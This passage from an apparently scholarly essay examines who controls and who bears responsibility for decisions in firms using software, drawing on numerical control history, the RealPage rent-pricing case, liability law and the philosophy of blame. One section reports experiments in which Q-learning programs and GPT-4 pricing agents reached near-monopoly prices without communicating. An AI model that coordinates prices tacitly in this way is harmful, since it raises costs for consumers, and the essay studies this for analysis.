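Comparing waste from orders a planner changed with waste from orders the planner left alone doesn't show whether the changes increased waste, because planners mostly step in when something unusual happens, such as a heatwave or a broken fridge. Suppose a grocer throws away £2 of yoghurt for every order the planner changed and £1 for every order left alone. The changed orders might have wasted £3 each if the planner had left them alone too. To measure the planner's effect, the grocer would have to let the planner change orders for some products chosen at random, block changes for the rest, and compare waste across all the products in each group.

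Field experiments can avoid this problem. Kesavan and Kushwaha ran one at a car-parts retailer to find out how managers' discretion affects profits, and Huelden and colleagues ran two at Zalando to measure how managers' interventions affect the company's commercial performance.

Whether an override lasts matters more to the question of control than whether it makes money. People may have a lot of control even if their overrides neither make nor lose money on average, because good and bad changes can cancel out.

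When a planner cuts an order, the grocer's software tends to make up for it in the next one, but a price cut has no such built-in correction. Customers pay the new price until a person or program changes it again. A manager who can override prices may therefore have more lasting control than one who can override orders, even if both do so equally often.

Head office can also give managers control over decisions and take it back. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) analyses a trial in which a pharmacy chain let its store managers set prices. It reports that the managers began to use this freedom, and warns that biases can lead managers to make poor decisions. If a firm learns from such a trial that its managers' price changes lose money, it can stop allowing them.

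### What a simulation leaves out

The Beer Game leaves out most of the ways people in a firm might notice a bad order. If a shop that normally buys 8 cases asks for 500, the game processes the order. A real supplier's salesperson would probably call to check for a typing mistake, and the shop's bank might refuse the payment. Software that looks dangerously powerful in the game might have much less effect in a firm with a credit limit and an accounts department that questions unusual orders. It might also have more effect than in the game if the accounts department has come to trust it.

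The game also fixes things that real firms fight over. It has one product, each firm has one supplier, and no firm can change supplier, renegotiate or go bankrupt. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out random disruptions and the complex structure of real supply networks. Because a simulated wholesaler cannot threaten to change supplier, the game cannot show how much control such a threat would give it.

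Model players don't necessarily behave like human players, even when their typical results are similar. Jiang and colleagues compare the variance of orders in their supply chains with the variance in earlier experiments on people.

| | Median variance | Mean variance |
|---|---|---|
| Four weaker DeepSeek models | 19 | 39 |
| People in one replication study | 20 | 8,434 |

The medians are almost equal, but the means are far apart because a few human players ordered absurd amounts and the models never went that far. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tests language models as stand-ins for people in operations experiments, describes this kind of gap in its title. A simulation with models might help a manager learn whether sharing information steadies orders, but it could seriously mislead a manager who wanted to know how often staff would cause a disaster.

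Long and colleagues could run the same 25 simulated weeks 30 times and compare the results. A firm cannot repeat a season this way. If a grocer's software orders far too much in October, she cannot tell whether it would have ordered sensibly on another run, and she will probably blame the weather or the customers.

Dhar suggests testing ordering software in "shadow mode", where it recommends orders from live data while human planners make their own, so that a firm can compare the two. The grocer could also have the program calculate the same morning's order 30 times before sending one. If all 30 answers fell between 290 and 310 tubs, she could reasonably leave the program alone. If they ranged from 200 to 900, she would know that the single figure her planner sees each morning depends partly on chance, and that the planner approves it without seeing how much it could have varied.

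## How far control lies outside the firm that runs the process

The planner who approves the yoghurt order each morning can change the quantity but not the formula, which somebody outside the shop probably wrote. Factories divided work in a similar way decades earlier, when engineers automated the machines that cut metal parts. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) used that history to argue that whoever chooses a technology also influences who will control the work. In his account, some of the control lay outside the factory, with a customer, the US Air Force.

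### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal to a precise shape. Machinists traditionally guided it with cranks and levers, so they also decided how fast the work went. After the Second World War, engineers wanted machine tools to run by themselves and still make many different parts. This meant storing the movements for each part on a tape, and the difficulty was getting them onto it.

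General Electric and a few smaller firms developed one solution, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced identical parts. With the other solution, numerical control, office staff described the part mathematically, worked out a path for the cutting tool and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the air force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated the first machine in 1952.

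With record-playback, the machinist who records the tape chooses the speed and number of the cuts, whereas with numerical control a programmer does. Noble reports that both systems were accurate to a thousandth of an inch. A consulting engineer who had worked on both at General Electric told him that record-playback left the machinist in control of the machine, while numerical control put management firmly in control. Managers there had reason to care who controlled the machines, because machinists had led the biggest strike in the company's history in 1946. In many shops machinists also held back output, partly because they expected lower piece rates if they worked faster.

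Noble presents control as only one of the reasons. The air force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not make. Between 1949 and 1959 the military also spent at least $62 million on numerical control, and the air force paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories.

The air force then pushed the industry to adopt a single programming language, APT, which needed large computers and highly trained programmers. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, but they had to switch if they wanted military contracts. Smaller shops that could not afford APT lost the chance of government work. The air force did not run these factories, but as a customer it strongly influenced how they programmed their machines.

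### What operators could still change

Managers gained less control than they expected. Drills wandered, cutters wore down and castings sprang out of shape, so somebody had to keep adjusting the machine. Operators had a dial for changing the programmed speed, and Noble often found every dial in a shop set to 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent of the intended speed, so that with the dials unchanged the work would run at 91 or 104 per cent of it. Other managers locked the dials, but then had trouble producing finished parts.

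Later machines let operators edit the program itself, and Noble compared how two factories used them. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit programs and often locked the controls. If a program failed at night, when no programmer was around, the machine could stand idle until morning. A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had the same types of machine and a similar number of employees. Its operators routinely rewrote programs, and a programmer approved the corrected tape. Their union had commissioned its own research on computer systems and won the right to take part in decisions about them.

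The comparison is good evidence that the machines did not determine who controlled them. It is weaker evidence about what most firms would do, because Noble considers Kongsberg unusual even for Norway.

Noble later developed his argument in a book, *Forces of Production* (1984). According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, most academic reviews were positive, but the labour historian David Brody accused him of dogmatism and pointed out that the military and companies wanted different things. Numerical control might have prevailed without any plan to weaken the machinists if the air force wanted complex wings and the companies wanted its money. Another historian, Merritt Roe Smith, admired the research but thought that Noble had neglected economic explanations.

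Kuttner, the president of a computer tooling company, wrote in the letters page of the *New York Review of Books* that aerospace plants like those in the book had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines, and that small workshops were the typical users. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, wrote there that he was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills. Noble's 1979 essay is less open to Fallows's objection, since it reports that deskilling had mostly failed to happen. But if Kuttner is right, the essay's description of a technology that only large firms could afford was soon out of date.

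### Buyers that control suppliers they do not own

Large private buyers can have the kind of influence that the air force had. Gereffi, Humphrey and Sturgeon (2005), in *The governance of global value chains*, set out a theory of when this happens. A value chain is the series of activities that brings a product from raw materials to its final customer, and a lead firm is a company that sets terms for suppliers it may not own. The theory explains the relationship between buyer and supplier by three variables:

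- how complex the information is that they have to exchange;
- how far they can codify it, for instance by writing a specification that needs no further explanation;
- how capable the available suppliers are of meeting the buyer's requirements.

These variables produce five forms of governance. The buyer's power over production generally increases down the table.

| Form | Complexity | Ease of codifying | Supplier's capability | What usually happens |
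|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Low | High | High | The two sides agree on a price and can easily leave |
| Modular | High | High | High | The buyer sends a specification, and the supplier decides how to meet it |
| Relational | High | Low | High | The two sides share know-how and depend on each other |
| Captive | High | High | Low | The buyer instructs and monitors a supplier that cannot easily leave |
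| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low | The buyer makes the product itself |

Three variables with two values each allow eight combinations, so three are missing. Gereffi and colleagues consider two unlikely, because simple information is rarely hard to codify. In the third, the information is simple and codified but the suppliers cannot meet the requirements, so the buyer does not use them.

One case is Kenya's fresh vegetable trade with the United Kingdom, where British supermarkets came to set requirements for how exporters grew and processed the crop. A buyer that sets such requirements can control a supplier without owning it.

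Suppose a small dairy makes 10,000 tubs of yoghurt a day and sells 8,000 of them to one supermarket chain. The chain specifies the recipe, the pot and the delivery times, and its inspectors visit the dairy. The dairy earns 5p on each tub it sells to the chain and 10p on each of the other 2,000, before fixed costs of £500 a day. Its daily profit is £400 + £200 − £500 = £100.

If the chain then demands a price cut of 3p a tub, the dairy will lose £140 a day by accepting. If it refuses and the chain leaves, it will lose £300 a day until it finds other customers or closes, so it is better off accepting, at least for a while. The dairy's owner still has the residual control rights, so she can turn down any instruction, but the chain has much of the real authority over what her factory makes. A more capable dairy with five large customers could refuse the cut, and the relationship would be closer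 to the modular form.

Suppose the chain's forecasting software starts writing orders directly into the dairy's production schedule. The dairy's manager used to read each order and decide when to make it, but now the schedule changes while she is asleep, and she has to notice the change and reverse it. If the connection also shows the chain the dairy's spare capacity and stock, the chain can judge more accurately how large a price cut the dairy would accept.

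Connecting the two firms' systems does not always strengthen the buyer. To connect them, the firms have to codify what they used to settle by telephone. If they use a common format, the dairy may find it easier to supply another chain, but if the format works only with this chain's software, leaving the chain becomes more expensive. Either way, one can explain who controls the dairy's schedule by naming the chain and describing its hold over the dairy, without treating the two companies as one agent.

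### Rent-setting software that competitors share

A software supplier can influence many competing firms at once. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US provider of commercial software for setting rents in ordinary blocks of flats. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement that ended the department's own case against the company. According to the department, two of RealPage's three products worked roughly as follows.

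1. The software collected data from landlords' records, including confidential information about new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.
2. It used the data, including data from competing landlords, to estimate supply and demand for a building's flats.
3. It recommended a rent for each type of flat and calculated prices for individual flats.
4. The landlord accepted or rejected the recommendation, or used a feature that accepted it automatically.

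RealPage's software also had "guardrails", rules that could override the model's figures. Suppose competitors' rents put the floor at $1,800 and the ceiling at $2,200. If the model calculated a rent of $1,700, the software would recommend at least $1,800, but if the model calculated $2,300, the software could recommend the full amount. The department alleged that this difference tended to push rents up.

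Landlords could reject a recommendation, although the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) alleges that RealPage used several strategies to get them to accept automatically. A landlord who charged $1,700 in spite of the software controlled the rent of her own flat but could not change the rule that produced her competitors' recommendations. This could matter a great deal in some cities, since WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

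The settlement returns some decisions to landlords. RealPage may not stop them from rejecting a price or make it harder to do so, and each landlord has to set the conditions for automatic acceptance. Limits on price changes must also be symmetrical. If a landlord lets recommendations go 5 per cent above the $2,200 ceiling, to $2,310, it must also let them go 5 per cent below the $1,800 floor, to $1,710.

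With narrow exceptions, RealPage can no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. It may still train its models on some confidential data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A monitor will check its compliance for at least three years.

The American Antitrust Institute (AAI 2026) asked the department how these terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The question is reasonable because landlords can behave alike without sharing data. If a hundred landlords use the same formula, which raises rents by 4 per cent whenever a building is nearly full, they will all respond to a busy summer in the same way. Requiring landlords to choose some of the settings helps only if they choose different ones.

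By early November 2026, there was no verdict on the main allegations. A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. Nine states are continuing the case, and a court refused to dismiss their claims around the start of October. A judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 date for a separate trial, according to Monterose's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* (2026).

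Renters have also sued. The court dismissed their case only for the defendants that settled, although the headline of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, suggests that it is over. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, those defendants are 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing, and the claims against RealPage continue. The formula for dividing the settlement money uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. On a rent of $2,000 that would be $40 to $260, but no court has found that renters overpaid by that much.

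### Pricing programs that never communicate

RealPage's customers shared a supplier. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested whether separate pricing programs could reach high prices without a shared supplier. In their main experiment, two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

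The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. In every round each program chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices, and for each pair the program kept an estimate of how much profit each of its own 15 prices would eventually bring. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had charged:

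new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

α determines how fast the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, determines how much weight it gives to later profits. Suppose α is 0.15, the old estimate is 6.0, the profit is 0.32 and the best estimate for the next round is 6.4. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4) = 6.06. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but it also tried random prices, less often over time.

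If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 a round. A monopolist running both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 from each. The programs gained on average 85 per cent of the difference in profit, so each earned about 0.32. With three programs the share fell to 64 per cent, and with four to 56 per cent.

To check whether the programs charged high prices merely because they had learned badly, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its competitor cut its own price in response, and both prices then rose again over several rounds. Against a competitor charging 1.92, a firm could earn about 0.41 in one round by charging 1.66, but because of the competitor's response it would then usually lose more than it had gained.

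The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to do this. A shop that set one price a day would need a thousand years to complete 365,000 rounds, so the experiment is a poor guide to what such programs would learn in a real shop, unless their owners trained them in a simulation first.

Language models need much less time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. They chose GPT-4 because it could find a good price when it had the market to itself. Each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices, sales and profits, and its own earlier plans. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

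Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. One included a warning against undermining profitability, and the other a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but they were higher with the first, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. The person who wrote the warning had some control over the price, perhaps without knowing it. The model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the exact prices are weak evidence about current models.

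Language models may also avoid competing by specialising in different products. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market this way. The firms had a memory of earlier rounds but did not communicate directly.

In the two-program experiments, neither owner alone can keep both prices near 1.92, because that depends on how the other firm's program responds. But either owner could end the high prices by installing a program that always charges 1.47, since the other firm would then do best by charging about 1.47 too.

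### Shareholders who could be in control

Shareholders are another possible source of outside control. In *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston used 2007 data to trace the owners and subsidiaries of 43,060 transnational companies, a network of about 600,000 companies and people with just over a million ownership links. They calculated that 737 shareholders could control 80 per cent of the value of these transnational companies, measured by revenue. A group of 147 companies that largely owned one another held nearly 40 per cent of the control over that value, and about three quarters of them were financial firms.

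Shareholders can accumulate so much control because it passes down a chain of companies more fully than profits do. If company A owns 60 per cent of B, and B owns 60 per cent of C, A has a claim to only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of C's profits. But A can outvote the other shareholders of B, and B can outvote the other shareholders of C, so A can control C.

Critics usually object that holding shares is not the same as exercising control. A fund manager may hold shares in thousands of companies on behalf of savers and never have an opinion on how any of them orders stock. Vitali and colleagues in effect accept part of this, because they define control as the chance of getting one's way against opposition, and a shareholder can have that chance without using it. Their study also does not show that the 147 companies acted together. Lehman Brothers was one of the 50 most powerful shareholders in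 their ranking for 2007, and it collapsed the following year.

As with Andon Labs and Luna, disagreements would be better evidence of who is in control. For instance, a large shareholder might tell a retailer's managers to stop replacing planners with software, and the managers might continue anyway.

### When the firm is too small a unit

In most of these cases, naming the outside controller is enough. The air force made its contractors adopt APT, and the supermarket chain can impose similar requirements on the dairy. In both cases the firm still runs the process, but under terms that another organisation can change.

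RealPage is also a named outside controller. The US government could change the rules behind a great many rent recommendations by settling with that one company. But explaining the effect on rents requires considering the landlords and RealPage as a group, because the same software would do little to align prices if only one landlord in a city used it. This group need not be an agent, since the landlords could all follow the same rule while each wanted only to fill her own building.

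The separate pricing programs are the strongest reason to look beyond the firm. They have no identifiable outside controller, and an investigator who examined only one would find a program that maximises its own firm's profit, as its owner intended. The price is high because of how the programs respond to each other, so the investigator would have to test them together.

The ownership network is not yet a reason to treat the 147 companies as a single unit. There would be a reason if they regularly voted together against their separate interests, but data on who owns whose shares cannot show whether they do.

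## Whether a composite can be held responsible

Suppose a software company updates the grocer's ordering program, and the new version orders yoghurt in cases of 100 tubs instead of single tubs. The planner's screen shows 300, as it does on most Tuesdays, so the planner lets the order go through. The supplier's software accepts it, and a lorry arrives with 30,000 tubs. The grocer refuses most of them, and the supplier has to throw out yoghurt worth £12,000.

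If the software company tested the update properly, the planner had no reason to doubt the number, and the supplier's checks worked as designed, nobody seems to deserve much blame for an expensive mistake. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility people bear according to leading theories and how much somebody should bear according to strong intuitions.

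Companies created such responsibility gaps long before they used AI. List discusses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppy practices at every level of the ferry company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the deaths. Blaming the company itself could fill the gap, but List warns that wanting someone to blame does not mean a suitable candidate exists. A hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the damage it does, even when people bear little responsibility for that damage.

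*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps AI creates come down to one of two older problems. The first is the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little. The second is whether a collective can itself be responsible. In the yoghurt example, the second problem is whether the grocery company, with its staff and software, is the kind of agent that can deserve blame.

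### Moral judgement in a mixed group

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that mixed groups, such as companies with AI agents among their buyers or inspectors, may often not be culpable for what they do, however bad it is. The argument has five steps.

1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties a carpet is annoying but not guilty.
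2. A company made up of people has this grasp through its members. Boeing's staff can recognise that they were wrong to cut corners, and Boeing can respond by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.
3. Current and near-future AI systems lack it, so a mixed group has to get it from its human members.
4. An agent is culpable for a particular action only if it could bring its moral grasp to bear on that action.
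5. A mixed group can do so only if people play a suitable part in producing the action.

A supermarket chain could therefore employ thousands of decent people and still not be culpable for a purchase that its software made without them. The third step is the most open to challenge. Storrs-Fox takes it from other philosophers, and a language model can already write a competent paragraph on why forced labour is wrong. Anyone who relies on this step has to explain what grasping a moral matter requires beyond the ability to write such a paragraph.

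Storrs-Fox leaves the exact roles that people need to fill for later, but an example suggests why the choice matters. Suppose a chain's AI buyer wants to move the yoghurt contract to a dairy that makes its staff work illegal night shifts. If a manager reads an inspector's report on the dairy before approving the contract, the chain can refuse it on moral grounds. If she sees only the price and delivery times, she takes part in the purchase but cannot consider what is morally wrong with it.

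In the second case, the chain may still be culpable for reckless delegation. People decided to let software choose suppliers without showing anyone how those suppliers treat their workers, and they could have seen where that would lead. Reckless delegation is different from knowingly buying from an abusive dairy, and perhaps less serious.

Storrs-Fox uses Britain's infected blood scandal to argue that blaming individuals may not be enough. The National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many individuals deserve blame for their parts in it, but some contributed little, understood little or acted under pressure, so the individuals' combined blame may fall far short of the seriousness of what happened. On this view, only the state was fully culpable.

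A variation is to blame only the human members, treated as a group agent of their own. Storrs-Fox replies that the humans in many mixed groups do not form such an agent. The left-handed employees of a company are not a group agent, because they have no group goals or coordination separate from the company's. Replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI systems would not make them one.

That reply works for a warehouse where people and AI agents fill alternate places in a line. It works less well for a company with an all-human board. The board meets, votes and keeps minutes, so it may well be a group agent in its own right, and one could blame it for authorising the AI buyer without blaming the rest of the company.

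Hormio (2024) argues in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors* that a company can be blamed even if it cannot take in new moral concerns and respond to them, and so is not a moral agent. In a hypothetical example, the online retailer Atlantis pays its warehouse workers badly and neglects their safety. Its board members may each care about safety, but each can vote for only two areas of investment, and too few choose safety. Hormio thinks Atlantis is fully responsible for the result because it maintains and expresses its own moral position, that fast deliveries matter more than workers' safety.

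If software set the pace of work under those priorities, Atlantis would presumably still express the same position, even if no manager thought about a particular shift. Storrs-Fox would ask whether anyone's moral judgement could have influenced that shift. But Hormio also relies on the moral agency of a company's members, so neither view gives much support to blaming a company that has no people in it.

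### Whether blaming the company shields individuals

The business ethicists Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the idea of a responsibility gap that somebody has to fill. They argue that a bad outcome does not come with a fixed amount of responsibility to assign, so a shortfall is no reason to blame a company.

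Bhargava and Velasquez also take seriously the worry that when a company is blamed, the individuals who carried out its act may never face justice, while shareholders, customers and cleaners who had nothing to do with it suffer the consequences. Defenders of corporate responsibility worry instead that if companies cannot be guilty, people will found them to commit wrongs on their behalf. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who founds a company for that purpose is already to blame for founding it.

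Their central argument covers two cases. If some of the people who carried out a company's act are to blame, the company has an excuse, because it acts only through its members and could not refuse what they made it do. They compare the company to a person whose brain a neuroscientist has tampered with. If none of the people are to blame, it does not follow that the company is. They imagine a mafia boss who plans to shoot a rival at a wedding. Before he can, the toddler in his arms fires the gun, thinking it is a toy, and kills the rival. The boss wanted the rival dead and the toddler is innocent, but the boss did not murder him, because his intention did not cause the death.

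The comparison with the neuroscientist is the weaker of the two because a neuroscientist interferes from outside, whereas a company is made up of its members and the procedures that combine their views. The mafia case supports a reasonable requirement that anyone who blames a company show how its goals led to the harm.

Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that companies are a poor model for AI systems, which neither consist of people nor act through them. If a racist programmer writes a program that approves mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs, the program goes on discriminating. But if all the members of a racist group changed their minds, they would start to change the group's policies too.

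A mixed group fits neither description. Even if a bank's entire staff reformed, the bank would still discriminate for as long as it used the old lending program, and it might not find out for years. But software can also make it easier to show the required link between a company's goals and a harm, because it may keep records of both. Investigators of the yoghurt order would find that the company's policy was to order 300 tubs and that the update broke the connection between the policy and the order. The grocery company therefore has a decent excuse, but it would have none if the records showed a target of 30,000 tubs.

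Blaming a company is logically compatible with blaming its managers, and Storrs-Fox would blame both. Whether managers escape blame in practice depends on what prosecutors do after a company pays a fine, which is an empirical question.

### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over the process. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

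One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of one crucial water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

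Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. She objects that attention focused on them, when designers had decided what the operators could see and managers had tolerated the clogging for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor.

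Her article opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver is a less clear example of a crumple zone than the operators, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

The planner who let the yoghurt order through is a clearer case. The log shows the planner's name, the number 300 and the time. Officially, the planner could have cancelled the order until seven, but a careful person looking at the same screen would have let it through too.

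A company might try to satisfy Storrs-Fox's condition by having a person approve everything its software does. If a planner has two hours to approve 2,000 orders, however, each order gets 3.6 seconds. The planner cannot exercise much judgement in that time, moral or otherwise. The approvals therefore do little to make the company culpable, although they do allow it to blame the planner.

### Transferring liability

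The yoghurt supplier may care more about who pays the £12,000 than about who is guilty. The law can decide who pays even if no one is culpable, and List proposes deciding this in advance. Regulators would permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems could be responsible for their actions, or if legal representatives took on that responsibility in full. Regulators might also require assets, guarantees or insurance to back that responsibility. The aim is to stop people from making risky decisions through software and then saying that "the algorithm did it".

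List would apply a similar rule to powerful companies, which would have to show that they can make moral judgements and act on them before operating in such settings. Society would decide which settings count. These would probably include a hospital's drug orders but not a shop's yoghurt orders, so the yoghurt supplier would have to rely on ordinary law or strict liability. List expects strict liability to encourage safer systems and lead owners to buy insurance.

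The legal scholars Beckers and Teubner (2023) argue in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* that no single rule suits every case, and that separate rules for every kind of machine would leave the law vulnerable to lobbyists. They propose three regimes, which vary according to how the software and the people work together.

The first liability regime covers delegated software, which carries out a task for someone and makes its own decisions along the way. One example is a Hong Kong tycoon who sued an investment broker for $23 million after a trading computer lost his money. Whoever delegates a task to software is liable for its wrong decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The second regime covers human-machine associations, in which people and programs work so closely together that nobody can tell whose mistake it was. For example, journalists and software could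 sift leaked documents together and accuse an innocent company. The law would attribute the mistake to the association as a whole and divide the cost among the parties behind it, according to how much each benefits from it and controls it.

The third regime covers interconnected systems, where programs react to one another and no single one can be identified as responsible. In the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, one trader's false orders set off the fall, but Beckers and Teubner attribute most of the damage to similar trading programs that reinforced each other. Victims of such an event would claim from a fund that the industry pays for. The authority running the fund could also order firms to repair the damage, slow the connections between their systems or shut a system down.

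The yoghurt order could fall under any of the three if the facts were slightly different. The percentages in the table are invented.

| How the order for 30,000 tubs came about | Regime | Who pays the supplier's £12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The program confused cases with tubs and ordered by itself | Delegated software | The grocer pays all of it |
| The planner and an AI assistant revised the order together over several messages, and nobody can separate their contributions | Human-machine association | With a 60 per cent share for the grocer and 40 per cent for the software company, they pay £7,200 and £4,800 |
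| Many shops' programs took each other's growing orders as a sign of shortage and ordered more | Interconnected systems | An industry fund pays, and a firm that provides a quarter of its money bears £3,000 |

The original story fits the first row best, because the planner only let the order through. Some lawyers would find it unfair that the grocer pays for a software company's bad update. Beckers and Teubner reply that the grocer took on the risk of delegating, and that product liability still covers the risks of programming, although they admit it leaves considerable gaps.

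The second regime is harder to apply than it appears in the table, because a court has to estimate how much control each party had, which is difficult to establish in an ensemble. The third regime avoids that problem but charges careful firms along with careless ones. It might suit the pricing programs that learned to charge high prices without communicating. But a grocer facing a bill for £12,000 would have good reason to argue that the order falls under the third regime too, so courts would need a clear test for telling the three situations apart.

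### What the law does now

In practice, courts usually hold a company responsible for what its software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong information that the airline's chatbot gave him about refunds. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, likewise prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm.

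The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and postponed much of the AI Act's enforcement to 2027 and 2028. A commentary published by AIhub in August 2026 describes both decisions as part of a regulatory retreat. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, covers software, but it compensates only individuals, so it would not help a yoghurt supplier.

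A US court has imposed liability directly on something close to a human-machine ensemble. Ooki DAO was a "decentralised autonomous organisation", in which holders of digital tokens could vote on how to run a trading program on a blockchain. The program's founders transferred control of it from their company to the DAO in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO for offering illegal trades and delivered the court papers through a help box on the DAO's website and an online forum. In June 2023 a federal judge in California ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the relevant statute, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close.

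The ruling only weakly supports the idea that an ensemble can act, because nobody defended the DAO in court and the judge decided the case by default. The regulator also had to define who belonged to the DAO, and it counted the token holders who had voted as members. One of its commissioners objected that this would discourage people from taking part. Under that rule, a holder who votes to stop an illegal practice could face liability that they might have avoided by never voting.

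A company might even operate without any people. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that existing law on limited liability companies makes this possible. A person sets up a company, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws as its only member. The company could go on owning property and making contracts. Other lawyers doubt that this works, partly because many US states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period.

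If a memberless company ordered the 30,000 tubs, the supplier could sue it but might not recover much. A company with £5,000 in the bank would leave £7,000 of the loss unpaid, with no owner to ask for the rest. List's requirement of assets or insurance would help cover the loss, but the company would still have no one whose moral judgement could make it culpable.

Legislators have considered making the software itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring "electronic persons" status for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. Beckers and Teubner would give software limited legal personhood only when it acts for somebody else. Idaho, by contrast, ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, as did Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from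 serving as company officers and keep liability with people and recognised organisations.

### Whether liability shows who acted

None of these laws settles who ordered the yoghurt. Suppose the supplier delivers to two shops on either side of a border, which have the same planners, programs and screens and place the same faulty order. Only one of the countries has adopted the optional article on unexpected orders in UNCITRAL's model law. If the supplier should have realised that the order was a mistake, it may bear the loss in that country, while the grocer bears it in the other.

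Strict liability is an even clearer example of liability without control, since an owner can owe compensation for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A firm that pays into an industry fund may never have dealt with the grocer. A party can also escape liability even though it had control. In its settlement, RealPage accepted limits on software that had influenced a great many rents, but did not admit wrongdoing.

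A judgment can be good evidence of control if the court had to investigate who could have changed the outcome, as it would when dividing liability under Beckers and Teubner's second regime. But the judgment is only as reliable as that investigation, and the judge in the Ooki DAO case heard only one side.

Liability can also change who has control afterwards. If the supplier must absorb the £12,000, it will probably program its software to hold any order more than ten times a shop's usual size until somebody telephones. If the software company must pay, it will probably test its next update for confusion between cases and tubs. A legislature might therefore reasonably place liability on whichever party could most cheaply gain the power to stop such an order, even if that party could not have stopped it when the 30,000 tubs went out.
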